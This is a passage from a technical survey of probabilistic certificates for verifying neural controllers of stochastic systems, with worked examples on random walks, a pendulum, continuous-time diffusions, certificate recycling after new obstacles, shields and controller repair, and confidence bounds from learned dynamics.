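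The running example is a random walk on the real line that starts between 2 and 3. Each step adds a number drawn uniformly from −2 to 1, so the walk drifts left, but it stops permanently if it passes 100. The task is to visit the region x ≤ 0 infinitely often. Because the walk can stop beyond 100, the probability of success is slightly below 1, and certificates that work only for probability 1 can't be used.

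The safety function is 5x/16 − 9, which is below −8 at the start and reaches 0 at x = 28.8, long before the trap. It falls by 5/32 per step on average, and each change lies within an interval of width 1. The probability of failure is therefore at most exp(−8 × 8 × 5/32) = exp(−10), or about 0.005%. While the automaton waits for a visit, the liveness function is 183.5 + 0.75x, which falls by 0.375 per step. It drops to about 37 at a visit and may then rise by up to 260.

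The program finds such functions by writing them as polynomials with unknown coefficients and passing the conditions to a constraint solver. It proved a reach-avoid probability of 99.99% for every task tested on this walk. In a second version, the noise pushes the walk to the right, and the program must also find a controller that pushes back.

| Task | Time, walk without control | Time, with controller search |
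|---|---|---|
| Reach x ≤ 0 once | 0.35 s | 0.39 s |
| Visit x ≤ 0 infinitely often | 27.3 s | 4.9 s |
| Reach x ≤ 0 without passing 100 first | 6.1 s | 18.9 s |
| Reach x ≤ 0 and never pass 100 | 27.8 s | 46.7 s |
| Never pass 100 | 28.6 s | 4.0 s |

These problems are easy, since the true chance that the uncontrolled walk ever passes 100 is below one in 10⁶⁰. But Henzinger and colleagues report that the best available solvers had difficulty with them, and they leave a stage-by-stage version to future work.

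The conditions also exclude the field's other benchmark systems. The safety function has to keep falling on average while the run stays safe. This is possible on the real line because the walk drifts towards minus infinity. In a bounded space such as the pendulum's box or the nine rooms, a polynomial has a lowest value and can't fall forever, so no certificate of this form proves any positive probability. Using a stochastic barrier function for the safety half could remove this restriction, because it only has to avoid rising on average.

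The liveness half has its own limitation, which *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) illustrates with a casino. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets a dollar at a time on a fair coin. The casino lends money to gamblers in debt, but biases the coin against them. With probability 1, the gambler eventually goes into debt and stays there. But the average time until the first debt is infinite, so no nonnegative function can fall by a fixed amount per step until then.

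Abate and Ichtchenko avoid this by proving separately that runs end up in suitable regions with probability 1 and that they are then likely to stay there. On systems with countably many states, such as the casino, their certificates can prove any omega-regular property to within an arbitrarily small error in the probability. Splitting the proof this way also works for continuous states, but their certificates don't yet cover that case. Kura and Unno (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, had found certificates that exist whenever a property holds with probability 1. Those certificates have probability distributions as values instead of numbers, which makes them hard to construct automatically.

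## The pendulum in continuous time

The pendulum certificates in earlier sections describe the rod only at time steps 0.05 seconds apart. A real rod also moves between steps, so a proof that it is probably safe at every step does not show that it is probably safe all the time.

Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous noise, shows how large the difference can be. Over h seconds, a particle in Brownian motion moves by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and variance h, independently of its earlier movements. Suppose the particle starts at 0 and every position above 1 is unsafe. After one second, it is above 1 with probability 15.9%. The probability that it has been above 1 at some point during that second is twice as high, 31.7%, because a particle that reaches 1 is equally likely to finish above or below it. Checking only at the end of the second therefore misses half the failures,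 and checking every hundredth of a second still misses about one in twelve.

A run can also pass through the target between two steps, and the time-stepped model does not count that success. The model's reach-avoid probability can therefore be too high or too low.

### Drift, diffusion and the generator

A stochastic differential equation describes the motion at every instant:

dX = b(X) dt + σ(X) dW.

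The drift b is the average rate of change of the state, including the effect of the controller. The diffusion σ is the strength of the noise, and W is Brownian motion. Over a short time h, the state changes by about b × h + σ × √h × Z, where Z is a standard normal variable.

A discrete-time certificate V has to fall on average over one step. Continuous time has no smallest step, so the condition applies to the rate at which the average of V changes. This rate is called the infinitesimal generator:

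LV(x) = the limit, as h goes to 0, of (average of V after time h − V(x)) / h.

With one state variable, a Taylor expansion gives a formula for it. The change in V is about V' × (bh + σ√h Z) + ½V'' × σ²hZ². Z averages 0 and Z² averages 1, so dividing the average change by h leaves

LV = bV' + ½σ²V''.

The second term is the effect of the noise. Where V curves upwards, random movements in both directions raise its average, and the drift has to outweigh this increase. With several state variables, the formula adds up a drift term for each variable and a second-derivative term for each pair of variables that the noise affects.

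Take the system dX = −X dt + 0.5 dW. Runs start at 0.5, the target is the interval from −0.4 to 0.4, and states 2 or more from zero are unsafe. For V(x) = 4x², the derivatives are V' = 8x and V'' = 8, so

LV = −8x² + ½ × 0.25 × 8 = 1 − 8x².

This is negative wherever |x| is above 0.354, which includes every state outside the target. V is 1 at the start and at least 16 at unsafe states, so the reach-avoid probability is at least 1 − 1/16, or 93.75%.

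The proof uses Dynkin's formula, which also appears in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026). By this formula, the average of V when a run stops equals its starting value plus the average integral of LV along the run. LV is at most −0.28 until the run reaches the target or becomes unsafe. V can't go below zero, so a run lasts at most 1/0.28, or about 3.6 seconds, on average, and therefore ends with probability 1. The average of V at the end is at most 1. V is 16 for runs that end in the unsafe set, so at most one run in 16 ends there.

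Solving LV = 0 between the target and the unsafe set gives the true failure probability, about four in ten million. A steeper certificate could get closer to this value, but the noise can make it invalid. V(x) = 16x⁴ would prove a reach-avoid probability of 99.6%, but it is invalid because the noise makes it rise on average out to |x| = 0.61, well outside the target.

Xue proved that a suitable polynomial exists for systems of this kind if the true probability is strictly above the threshold at every initial state. As in discrete time, his proof approximates a discounted value function, which here weights a run that reaches the target at time T by e^(−αT). In the example, a polynomial therefore exists that can be used to prove the 99.9999% probability, but the theorem again sets no limit on its degree.

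The theorem assumes that the noise acts in every direction and that the regions have smooth boundaries. The continuous-time pendulum has noise only on its velocity, and its regions are rectangles, which have corners. It may still have a certificate, but the theorem does not guarantee one.

### The swing-up task

Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, introduced the first neural certificates for continuous-time stochastic systems, and presented them at the AAAI conference in 2025. One of their test systems is a pendulum that starts near its hanging position. With θ for the angle from upright, v for the angular velocity and u for the controller's output between −1 and 1, its equations are

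dθ = v dt

dv = (19.62 sin θ + 160u − 2.67v) dt + 2 dW.

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, give the regions as follows:

- The state box allows angles up to 2π and velocities up to 20 in either direction.
- Runs start within 45 degrees of hanging straight down (θ = π), with a velocity of at most 1 either way.
- The target contains every state where the rod is above the horizontal (θ within π/2 of zero) and its velocity is at most 4 either way.
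- The unsafe set consists of two corners of the box, where the rod has turned more than 270 degrees from upright and is still turning away at a velocity of 10 or more.

The rod is also upright at θ = 2π, but the target does not include that angle, so a controller can't succeed by rotating the rod the wrong way.

The motor can accelerate the rod at 160 radians per second squared, while gravity contributes at most 19.62, so the controller can lift the rod directly without first swinging it back and forth to build momentum. The noise is much stronger than in the discrete-time pendulum. Over 0.05 seconds, a diffusion of 2 typically changes the velocity by 0.45, compared with at most 0.02 in the discrete-time version. Full torque changes the velocity by about 8 in the same time, so a good controller can still correct the disturbances.

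The threshold for reaching the target safely is 95%. Neustroev and colleagues also required the rod to stay in the target afterwards, but Kong and colleagues left this requirement out.

### A neural certificate for a stochastic differential equation

The reach-avoid part of the certificate closely resembles a RASM. V must again be nonnegative, at most 1 on the initial set, and at least 1/(1 − p) (20 for a threshold of 95%) on the unsafe set. The fourth condition, expected decrease, becomes LV < 0 at every state outside the target and unsafe sets.

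V must also have continuous second derivatives. The ReLU networks from the discrete-time methods cannot be used here because their slope jumps, so the certificate networks use smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

To train the network, the learner samples states and computes the drift and diffusion at each one. It combines them with the derivatives of V, which standard software computes exactly, and adds a penalty for any state where a condition fails. Unlike the discrete-time learner, it doesn't need to sample disturbances, because it uses the generator's formula.

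The verifier then divides the box into cells and uses interval arithmetic to bound V, its first and second derivatives, the drift and the diffusion over each cell, which together give an upper bound on LV for that cell. For the example V = 4x², a single cell from 0.4 to 2 is enough. The drift lies between −2 and −0.4 and V' lies between 3.2 and 16, so their product is at most −1.28, and adding 1 for the noise gives a bound of −0.28. For a neural network the bounds are much looser, because errors grow from layer to layer and are larger still for second derivatives.

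When Kong and colleagues ran this program on the pendulum without the staying requirement, it proved a 95% reach-avoid probability in an average of 129 seconds over five runs, using about 49,000 cells. The program did not change the controller, a pre-trained network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons.

Continuous time also makes it simple to handle runs that leave the box. Kong and colleagues define the edge of the box as part of the unsafe set. A continuous path can't leave the box without touching the edge, so every run that leaves has already failed, whereas in discrete time a run can jump over the edge. Under this definition, V must be at least 20 along all four edges of the pendulum's box, and the 95% bound is valid only if the program enforces this there as well as in the two corners.

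A continuous-time proof assumes that the controller reacts at every instant, but a digital controller reads the state at intervals and holds its torque in between. With this motor, holding full torque for 0.01 seconds changes the velocity by about 1.6. For the proof to cover the certified network running on a computer, an engineer would have to include this delay in the model or bound its effect.

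### What staying adds to reaching

A reach-avoid guarantee ends when the rod first enters the target, and the rod may then fall out again. A reach-avoid-stay specification also requires the system to remain in the target. If no run can leave the target, a reach-avoid proof is enough. Earlier work on stability assumed this, which for a pendulum requires a controller that already keeps the rod balanced.

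Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, dropped the assumption. Their certificate, a stabilising ranking supermartingale, is a nonnegative function V that must also meet two conditions:

- V falls by at least ε on average at every state where V is at least some level M.
- Outside the region where the system should stay, V is at least M + L_V × Δ + δ, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V, Δ is the largest distance the system can move in one step, and δ is a positive number.

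The first condition ensures that every run reaches the inner region where V ≤ M. When a run leaves the inner region, V is at most M + L_V × Δ after that step. By the maximal inequality, the run then reaches the outside before it returns to the inner region with probability at most

p = (M + L_V × Δ) / (M + L_V × Δ + δ).

Ansaripour and colleagues conclude that a run leaves the outer region N times with probability at most p^N, so it eventually stays inside with probability 1. But p only bounds the chance of escaping the outer region during a single excursion from the inner region. A run that returns safely to the inner region can leave it again, and with enough excursions it will eventually escape.

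A random walk on the integers gives a counterexample. Away from zero, each step goes towards zero with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. At zero, the walker moves to 1 or −1 with equal probability. It should stay in the region from −2 to 2. With V(x) = |x| and M = L_V = Δ = δ = 1, both conditions hold, because V falls by 0.6 on average wherever it is at least 1, and V is at least 3 outside the region. Here p = 2/3. Yet the walker leaves the region infinitely often with probability 1 and spends about 3.9% of its time outside.

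If the noise is bounded, one can prove that the system stays within bounds by finding a region that no disturbance can push it out of. The discrete-time pendulum controller built by hand earlier has such a region. If the angle is within 0.44 of zero and the velocity within 0.24, both stay within those limits after the next step, whatever the noise. No such guarantee is possible for the smaller target, where both must be within 0.2, because an unlucky series of disturbances will eventually push the rod out with probability 1, although this would take an extremely long time.

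Ansaripour and colleagues tested their method on a discrete-time pendulum whose angle and velocity both range from −3 to 3. The region where the rod should stay covers 98% of this state space, leaving out only two narrow strips at the edges, so even a valid proof would not show that the rod stays near upright. The learner-verifier loop found a certificate in four rounds and 2,619 seconds, compared with five rounds and 3,660 seconds for a 2D linear system.

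The continuous-time certificate of Neustroev and colleagues handles staying in the target similarly. It uses a low level of V around the upright position and a higher level that V reaches at the edge of the target, and it requires V to decrease on average wherever its value is between the two. If the higher level is ten times the lower one, a run that rises above the lower level has at least a 90% probability of returning to it before leaving the target. Like p, this probability covers only one excursion, because V does not have to decrease where it is already below the lower level.

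Their theory also assumes that the noise vanishes at the point where the system should settle. The system can then stay near that point forever, as in dX = −X dt + 0.5X dW. For V = x², the generator is −2x² + 0.25x² = −1.75x², which is negative everywhere except at zero. The maximal inequality therefore applies to the entire future of the run. From x = 0.1, the probability of ever leaving the interval from −0.4 to 0.4 is at most 0.01/0.16, or 1/16.

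The pendulum breaks this assumption because its diffusion is 2 at every state. The torque is limited, so in every second the noise has at least a fixed, tiny chance of throwing the rod out of the target. The probability of staying forever is therefore zero for every controller, and the certificate can only bound the chance of escape in a single excursion. A meaningful requirement would set a time limit, such as staying in the target for an hour. A certificate that may rise slowly on average, like the c-martingales described earlier, could prove such a requirement.

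### Training on the bounds

In a learner-verifier loop, a certificate that meets the conditions at the learner's sample states can still fail the verifier's checks. Kong and colleagues avoid this mismatch by training directly on the verifier's bounds. For every cell, their program computes how badly V could violate each condition anywhere in it, and the loss is the sum of these worst cases. For example, if V could be as high as 1.3 in a cell that touches the initial set, the cell adds 0.3 to the loss.

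When the loss reaches zero, all four conditions hold at every state and the proof is complete. None of them holds by construction. Even nonnegativity, which the discrete-time networks guarantee through their output layer, is a term in the loss here.

The interval bounds are differentiable functions of the network's weights, so gradient descent can reduce them, either by correcting V or by changing the network so that its bounds become tighter. During training, the program also periodically splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions comfortably.

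Kong and colleagues prove that if a network satisfies the conditions strictly, its loss falls to zero once the cells are small enough. The proof does not guarantee that training will find such a network. If the program runs out of time, it returns "UNSAT", which here means only that it has not found a solution, although the label usually means that none exists.

To train a controller at the same time, the program computes the bound on LV with the controller inside the drift and updates both networks to reduce the loss. The other three conditions don't involve the controller. Users can start with a controller trained by reinforcement learning and can raise the threshold gradually during training.

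The table compares the method with that of Neustroev and colleagues for fixed controllers and a threshold of 95%. The times are averages over five runs. Apart from the pendulum, the systems are versions of geometric Brownian motion, in which the noise on each variable is proportional to its value and the drift pulls the state towards zero.

| System | 2025 method | Cells | Training on bounds | Cells |
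|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 129 s | 49,306 | 423 s | 9,227 |
| Brownian, 2 variables | 54 s | 92,911 | 14 s | 607 |
| Brownian, 3 variables | Out of memory | 434,186 | 640 s | 7,319 |
| Brownian, 4 variables | Not run | – | 1.2 hours | 61,228 |
| Brownian, 5 variables | Not run | – | 31.7 hours | 342,208 |

On the pendulum, the new method needed less than a fifth as many cells but took more than three times as long, probably because it recomputes the bounds throughout training instead of once at the end. Both methods reached the threshold, so the pendulum result is no reason to prefer the new one for certifying a fixed controller. The new method's advantage appears with three or more variables, where the older program ran out of memory. Adding a fifth variable multiplied the new method's time by 27, and at that rate a problem with six would take about five weeks.

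The larger systems are also easier than one would expect from their size. With five variables, the 20th power of the distance from zero is a valid certificate. Its generator is negative everywhere except at zero, and its lowest value on the unsafe corner is 133 times its highest value on the initial set. It therefore proves a probability of 99.2% without any training, as long as leaving the box does not count as a failure. Finding a neural certificate in five dimensions took 31.7 hours, but the problem itself can be solved in much less time.

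Joint training may be the more useful advance, since Neustroev and colleagues certified only fixed controllers. Kong and colleagues trained a pendulum controller and its certificate together in 291 seconds with 3,944 cells, less than they needed to certify the existing controller. One likely reason is that the new controller has a single hidden layer of eight neurons, which gives tighter interval bounds than three layers of 64. Joint training can also steer the controller towards behaviour that is easy to certify.

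Joint training also reached 95% on three other systems. It took 342 seconds on a two-variable Brownian system whose target excludes zero, and 3.9 hours on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables. It took 22.8 hours on a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which had to go from near-hover to forward flight. All simulated runs of the four controllers succeeded, which suggests that the true probabilities are well above 95%. The experimenters set 95% as the threshold, and it was not the highest they could prove.

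### Random samples in place of cells

For systems with more variables, Kong and colleagues offer a second method that needs no cells. It first trains V in the usual way and then freezes every layer except the last. V and LV are linear in the last layer's weights, so a linear program can choose these weights to maximize the unsafe level while satisfying the conditions at a large random sample of states. With a million samples, the method took 30 seconds on the pendulum and gave a bound of 99.7%. On a Brownian system with ten variables, it took 94 seconds and gave 99.9994%.

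These figures are not proven bounds on the reach-avoid probability. For the pendulum, the theorem shows with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹ that the conditions hold everywhere except in a set that a random sample has at most a 0.0056% chance of hitting. The 99.7% bound follows only if the conditions hold in that set too.

A set this small can still affect every run. Given how the program samples the pendulum's states, the exceptional set could be a ring around the target about 0.0016 wide, which every run would have to cross. If V rises steeply on average in the ring, the certificate proves nothing about the probability of reaching the target. Nothing suggests that the trained networks behave like this, but the theorem does not exclude it. One could use the sampling method to find a promising certificate quickly and then check it with cells. That check is feasible for the pendulum but not yet for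 systems with ten variables.

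## Obstacles that appear after certification

A certificate covers one set of dynamics and one arrangement of obstacles. If someone leaves a crate in a corridor or spills water on the floor, the certificate no longer matches the robot's surroundings. Certifying the controller again can take many minutes, during which the robot either stops or runs without a guarantee. The response that takes the least computation is to keep the controller and the certificate and calculate how much of the probability bound still holds.

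### How much of the bound survives

Lutz and colleagues presented a method for this, VeRecycle, at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The user has to know where the change is, but not what it does. Let V be the RASM, p the old threshold and m the lowest value of V in the changed region. If m is at least 1, the new bound is

min(p, 1 − 1/m).

If m is below 1, the method gives no bound.

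The proof lowers the certificate's unsafe level from 1/(1 − p) to m, or keeps it at 1/(1 − p) if m is higher. V is then at or above the level at every changed state, and a RASM doesn't have to fall on average at such states. At every other state, V and the possible next states and their probabilities are the same as before, so the average of V after one step is unchanged, even if some of the next states lie in the changed region. The whole region can also count as unsafe, because V is at or above the new level throughout it, so the formula covers a new obstacle as well as a slippery floor.

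In the walk on positions 0 to 4, the certificate with values 0, 1, 4, 13 and 40 proves a 97.5% chance of success from position 1. If the walk's behavior at position 3 changes in an unknown way, the bound drops to 1 − 1/13 = 92.3%, because the certificate's value there is 13. In the worst case, every visit to position 3 ends in failure, and the exact probability of success is 20/21, or 95.2%. If the change is at position 2, the bound is 75% and the exact worst case is 80%. If it is at position 1, where the walk starts, the bound is zero.

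An obstacle may also appear during a run. If V(x) is below m at the current state x, the maximal inequality then gives a lower bound of 1 − V(x)/m. For a walker at position 2 when position 3 changes, this bound is 1 − 4/13 = 69.2%, while the exact worst case is 76.2%.

Lutz and colleagues also prove that the same certificate can't support a higher bound without more knowledge of the change. The new dynamics might hold the system still, and V would then stop falling in the changed region. Their proof doesn't account for changes inside the target, where a RASM doesn't have to fall. If those changed states remain safe, leaving them out when computing m may give a better bound.

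For a neural certificate, the program covers the changed region with small boxes and uses interval bound propagation to find lower and upper estimates of m. The lower estimate gives a sound bound. The upper estimate shows how much this bound could improve with smaller boxes, so the program stops refining when the bound cannot meet the desired threshold.

### A spill in the nine rooms

The test uses the nine-room building from the section on long tasks. The stage from the middle room (1,1) to its right-hand neighbour (2,1) has a certified bound of 88%. Water then makes the bottom right room, (2,0), unpredictable. VeRecycle lowers the bound to 70%, which means V falls to about 3.3 somewhere in that room, compared with the old unsafe level of 8.3.

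The robot does not need to enter the wet room on this stage, and the noise moves it by at most 0.005 per step along each axis, compared with 0.1 for a full action. The drop in the bound therefore probably reflects a weakness in the certificate more than a real risk that the robot will enter the room. The original proof required high values only on the walls, so training did not have to raise V in a room off the route. Lutz and colleagues call a certificate "tight" if V is at or above the unsafe level in every room except those where the stage starts and ends. Only two of their nine stages had tight certificates.

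The effect on the complete task is larger. The best route from (0,0) to (2,2) originally ran through the centre of the wet room, so its bound drops to zero. The program recomputes the bound for every stage and searches for the route with the highest product. It finds a way through (0,1), (1,1) and (1,2), with a bound of

0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62 = 34.4%.

The paper reports this as at least 33%. No network needs retraining, because the new route consists of policies that already have certificates.

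The experiments compared VeRecycle with the learner-verifier loop of Badings and colleagues, run with the changed room added to the unsafe set. Across 63 combinations of stage and changed room, the loop took an average of 919 seconds to find a new certificate from scratch, and about a tenth of that when it started from the old certificate. VeRecycle was three orders of magnitude faster than full recertification, which puts it at around one second.

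The table gives the average bound for the complete task after each kind of change.

| Method | Changed room next to the final room | Other changed rooms | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeRecycle | 24% | 44% | 38% |
| Retraining from the old certificate | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Certifying from scratch | 19% | 21% | 20% |

VeRecycle does worst when the change is next to the final room, because the last stages of all the available routes have loose certificates there and a single change affects all of them. Elsewhere it matches retraining with a small fraction of the computation. A sensible procedure is to run VeRecycle first and retrain only if the remaining bound is too low.

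### Overriding the controller's actions

If the obstacle blocks the only route, lowering the bound doesn't help, because the controller will still drive into the obstacle. One remedy is a shield, a program that checks each action before it takes effect and replaces any that fail. *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Xia and Cosner, 2026) uses a certificate as the check.

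Their systems move in continuous time, and the controller can influence them only at moments of contact, such as when a foot lands or a player kicks a ball. The certificate V shares a RASM's first three conditions, with λ as the unsafe level. Between contacts, V must fall at a fixed average rate wherever it is below λ and the system is outside the target. At each contact, V's average value afterwards must not exceed its value before.

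The shield enforces the condition at contacts. It computes the average of V after the proposed action, and if this is higher than V's current value, it substitutes an action that meets the condition. The proof of the bound uses only this inequality, so it applies to any underlying policy. However, an action that meets the condition must exist at every contact the system can reach, and someone has to verify this beforehand. The proof also has to rule out infinitely many contacts in a finite time. In the ball example, every kick gives the ball a speed of at least 0.6 metres per second, so it rolls for about a second before the next kick.

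The ball has to travel 16 metres across a field with three obstacles and stop within half a metre of a point. The player kicks it each time it has almost stopped, choosing a speed and a direction, and noise alters both. The certificate adds up three quantities:

- 0.06 for each metre between the target and the place where the ball should stop;
- a penalty for each obstacle that the predicted path approaches, rising from 0 at a clearance of 0.6 metres to 20 at contact;
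- a small amount for the time the ball still has to roll.

Suppose the player aims straight at the target and the predicted path passes 0.15 metres from an obstacle. The penalty formula gives 14.8, and V was below 1 before the kick, so the shield rejects the kick. The shield in the experiment also requires every kick to stay at least 0.6 metres from obstacles along its whole path, whatever the noise, and to stop at least 1.2 metres from every obstacle. If the shield rejects the proposed kick, it tries combinations of four speeds and 25 directions and picks the permitted one with the largest average fall in V.

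The proven bound comes from the starting value. The furthest starting point is about 16.1 metres from the target, so the distance term is 0.966, and the other terms bring V to at most 0.967. V has to reach 20 before the ball can hit an obstacle. By the maximal inequality, the probability of this is at most 0.967/20, so

reach-avoid probability ≥ 1 − 0.967/20 = 0.95165,

which the paper gives as 0.951.

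Xia and Cosner also simulated 200 episodes with and without the shield. Under the original policy, which ignores the obstacles, the ball hit an obstacle in 68 episodes. With the shield, it reached the target in all 200. The shield replaced 60% of the kicks, or three to four of the six in a typical episode.

The shielded policy almost certainly succeeds more often than its lower bound of 0.951. If its true success probability were 0.951 in every episode, the chance of 200 successes in a row would be about one in 20,000. But the 200 successes don't prove that the policy always succeeds. By the 3/n rule for simulations, they alone show only, with 95% confidence, that its average failure rate is below about 1.5%.

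The proof of the ball example relies partly on numerical approximation. Interval arithmetic over 580,000 boxes confirmed the condition on the rolling ball. For the condition at kicks, the program approximated the averages numerically, with an estimated error of less than 0.00002 against a margin of 0.005.

The experiment also did not test an obstacle that appears without warning. The original policy did not account for the obstacles, but the designers of the certificate knew about all three. Adding a fourth would mean adding another penalty to V, which is quick, and then checking again that a permitted kick exists everywhere. This check could fail for a long wall across the field, because the ball might first have to move away from the target to get round it, which would raise V.

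### Repairing controllers in systems without noise

A shield has to check actions for as long as the obstacle remains. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead makes one repair around the obstacle and reuses it in every later run. Its systems have no noise, and its certificates prove safety but not arrival at a target. Such a certificate is a function B that is at most 0 on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set. At each step, the new value of B must be at most λ times the previous value, for some λ between 0 and 1.

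The program draws a box around the new obstacle and leaves the old controller and certificate in place outside it. Inside, it needs a new certificate, which it looks for in three stages:

1. It keeps the controller and all but the last layer of an existing certificate network, and finds new weights for that layer by linear programming.
2. If no weights work, it also adjusts the controller inside the box.
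3. If that fails too, it retrains both networks, but only for the box.

It then checks the states where runs enter or leave the box to make sure a crossing can't take the system from a safe value to an unsafe one.

The method succeeded for all five obstacles on each of four benchmarks. Where retraining from scratch also succeeded, local repair was 17.3 times faster on average. The controllers' rewards fell by an average of 16.2% after five obstacles. On a pendulum without noise, repair for the first obstacle used all three stages and took 932 seconds. Repairs for the next two took 83 and 86 seconds because the program could adapt the certificate from the previous repair. Retraining from scratch did not succeed within two hours for any of these three obstacles.

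The size of the box around the obstacle affects the repair. On the pendulum, the repair failed with a margin of 0.6 times the default. At 1.4 times the default, it succeeded only after local retraining, which took 863 seconds. Lv and colleagues suggest starting with a box twice the size of the obstacle.

Another program, ReachECO, repairs a controller after verification fails. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) applies it to controllers that divide the state space into cells and use a single action in each. The verifier starts with boxes that cover the initial set and computes boxes that contain every state reachable after one step, two steps and so on. If a box touches the unsafe set, the program looks for another action that would have avoided it. If there is none, it goes back a step and looks for an action that keeps the system safe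 for one step longer. A car that hasn't crashed may already be going too fast to brake in time, so the action to correct can come many steps before the crash.

A constraint solver then looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the corrections together. The program changes only those cells and verifies the result again. Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller it returns as safe is safe for the stated horizon, and that the search always ends. If the search considers every action, it finds a repair whenever the verifier's boxes are tight enough to confirm one.

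In a cruise control task, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe over an infinite horizon. This took 19 seconds on average when the program was given only the collision states, and 2 seconds when it was also given the states from which a collision was unavoidable. In a second task, a car controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier couldn't prove it safe. Changing 39 cells took 42 seconds and made a proof possible. The first proof attempt may have failed because the simulations missed a rare failure, or because the verifier's boxes were too loose.

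Both methods need a model of the system, but Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, need only the ability to run it. They monitor a neural controller and its certificate, record every state where the system is unsafe or the certificate breaks one of its conditions, and retrain both networks on these states. A second version of the monitor estimates how soon a violation could occur and warns in advance.

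Yu and colleagues tested the method on a drone flying among 1,024 others. The drone spent 93.99% of the time outside the unsafe set with the original controller and 99.13% with the repaired one. Retraining only on actual safety violations, without monitoring the certificate, gave 96.61%. These figures are shares of time, not of successful flights. The method gives no guarantee for the repaired controller, whose certificate still broke one of its conditions about 9% of the time. They recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

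### Why these repairs don't carry over to noisy systems

Without noise, once the system is in a state where the certificate B is at or below 0, it can't reach a state where B is positive. Only the sign of B matters, so Lv and colleagues can multiply the local certificate by any positive number to make it fit the old one.

In a noisy system, a run of bad disturbances can carry the state across a level of V, and the probability bound depends on how high the unsafe level is relative to the starting value. The old and new certificates must therefore use the same scale. They also affect each other near the edge of the box, because the expected value of V after one step can depend on states on both sides.

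In the walk, suppose position 3 becomes an obstacle and we try to keep the 97.5% bound by raising V there from 13 to 40. From position 2, the average of V after one step becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 40 = 8.8, which is higher than the current value of 4. The decrease condition therefore fails at position 2, even though we changed V only at position 3. In a walk that always steps down, the same change would not affect position 2. VeRecycle avoids the problem by leaving V unchanged and lowering the bound.

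Noise also changes what can be concluded from a failed run. Without noise, the starting state determines the whole run, so one collision proves that the controller is unsafe. Every earlier state on that run leads to the collision under the same controller, and the repair can start from any of them.

A specification with a 95% threshold allows up to 5% of runs to fail, including by collision. A controller that succeeds 99% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 runs, and no such failure shows that it violates the specification. A controller with a true success rate of exactly 95% would fail ten or more times in 100 runs about 3% of the time. Retraining on the states of a failed run may therefore change actions that were correct, because the run may have failed only due to noise.

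Monitoring the certificate has the same difficulty. From position 1 of the walk, V rises from 1 to 4 on one step in five, even though the certificate is valid. A monitor that checks whether V falls at every step would report each rise as a violation. The correct test compares V at a position with its average over many next states reached from that position. A simulator can restart from one state as often as needed, but a machine in operation rarely returns to exactly the same state.

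One might instead treat bounded noise as adversarial and make ReachECO's boxes large enough to contain every possible next state. A successful repair would then prove that the system never becomes unsafe. This guarantee is stronger than a 95% threshold requires, and it may be that no controller can achieve it.

An opponent can also keep the state from reaching the target when random noise would not. In the earlier system x' = 0.5x + w, where w is +0.2 or −0.2, a run with random noise reaches the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 with probability 1, but an opponent who always picks +0.2 can hold the state at 0.4 forever. The present search gives only a yes or no for each box. To prove a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the program would have to track how likely each box is and divide the permitted 5% of failures among the boxes.

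The first stage of Lv and colleagues' repair looks easiest to adapt to noise. With a fixed controller, the average of V after one step is still linear in the weights of V's last layer. If the region where V has to fall is also fixed, linear programming can find these weights. However, the constraints must now cover every state from which the noise can carry the system into the box. The second and third stages would again train a controller and a certificate together under noise, as in the pendulum repair that timed out in 2022. Yu and colleagues name noisy systems as future work for their method.

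## Systems whose dynamics or noise must be learned from data

Engineers rarely have exact equations for a machine and almost never know the exact distribution of its noise. They have to estimate both from measurements, so a proof about the estimated model applies to the machine only to the extent that the model is accurate.

Suppose an engineer observes ten steps of the walk on positions 0 to 4, sees eight go down, and estimates the down-probability as 0.8. The certificate V, with values 0, 1, 4, 13 and 40, then proves at least a 97.5% chance of success from position 1. If the true down-probability is 0.7, the chance is only about 95.3%, as noted earlier, so the bound is false. The certificate fails because the expected value of V one step after position 1 is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which is higher than its value of 1 at that position. Ten steps are too few to reveal the error, since a walk with a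 down-probability of 0.7 has a 38% chance of going down in at least eight of them.

### Probability over the noise and confidence over the data

The engineer doesn't need the exact down-probability, because the same certificate proves a success probability of at least 97.5% whenever the down-probability is at least 0.75. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of a sample average, gives the amount of data needed. If the down-probability is below 0.75, the chance that at least 80% of 1,382 independent steps go down is at most 0.1%. An engineer who observes such a sample can claim with 99.9% confidence that the walk succeeds from position 1 with probability at least 97.5%. If 80 of only 100 steps go down, the same calculation gives lower bounds of 0.614 on the down-probability and 89.1% on the success probability.

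The 97.5% is a probability over the noise in future runs, while the 99.9% is a confidence over the data. If many engineers each collected their own sample and followed this procedure, at most one in a thousand would make a false claim. A bound computed from a misleading sample is wrong for every later run, so a thousand robots certified from one data set share the same risk.

Before the engineer collects any data, the chance of obtaining this claim and then seeing the next run fail is at most the sum of the two error rates, 0.1% + 2.5% = 2.6%. The 0.1% limits how often the procedure produces a false claim, but more than 0.1% of the claims made may be false. If the down-probability is 0.7, for example, every claim of 97.5% is false, though engineers will rarely make one. Someone who tests 50 certificates on the same data, each at 99.9% confidence, can be only 95% confident that all the resulting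 claims are true.

### A distribution over models

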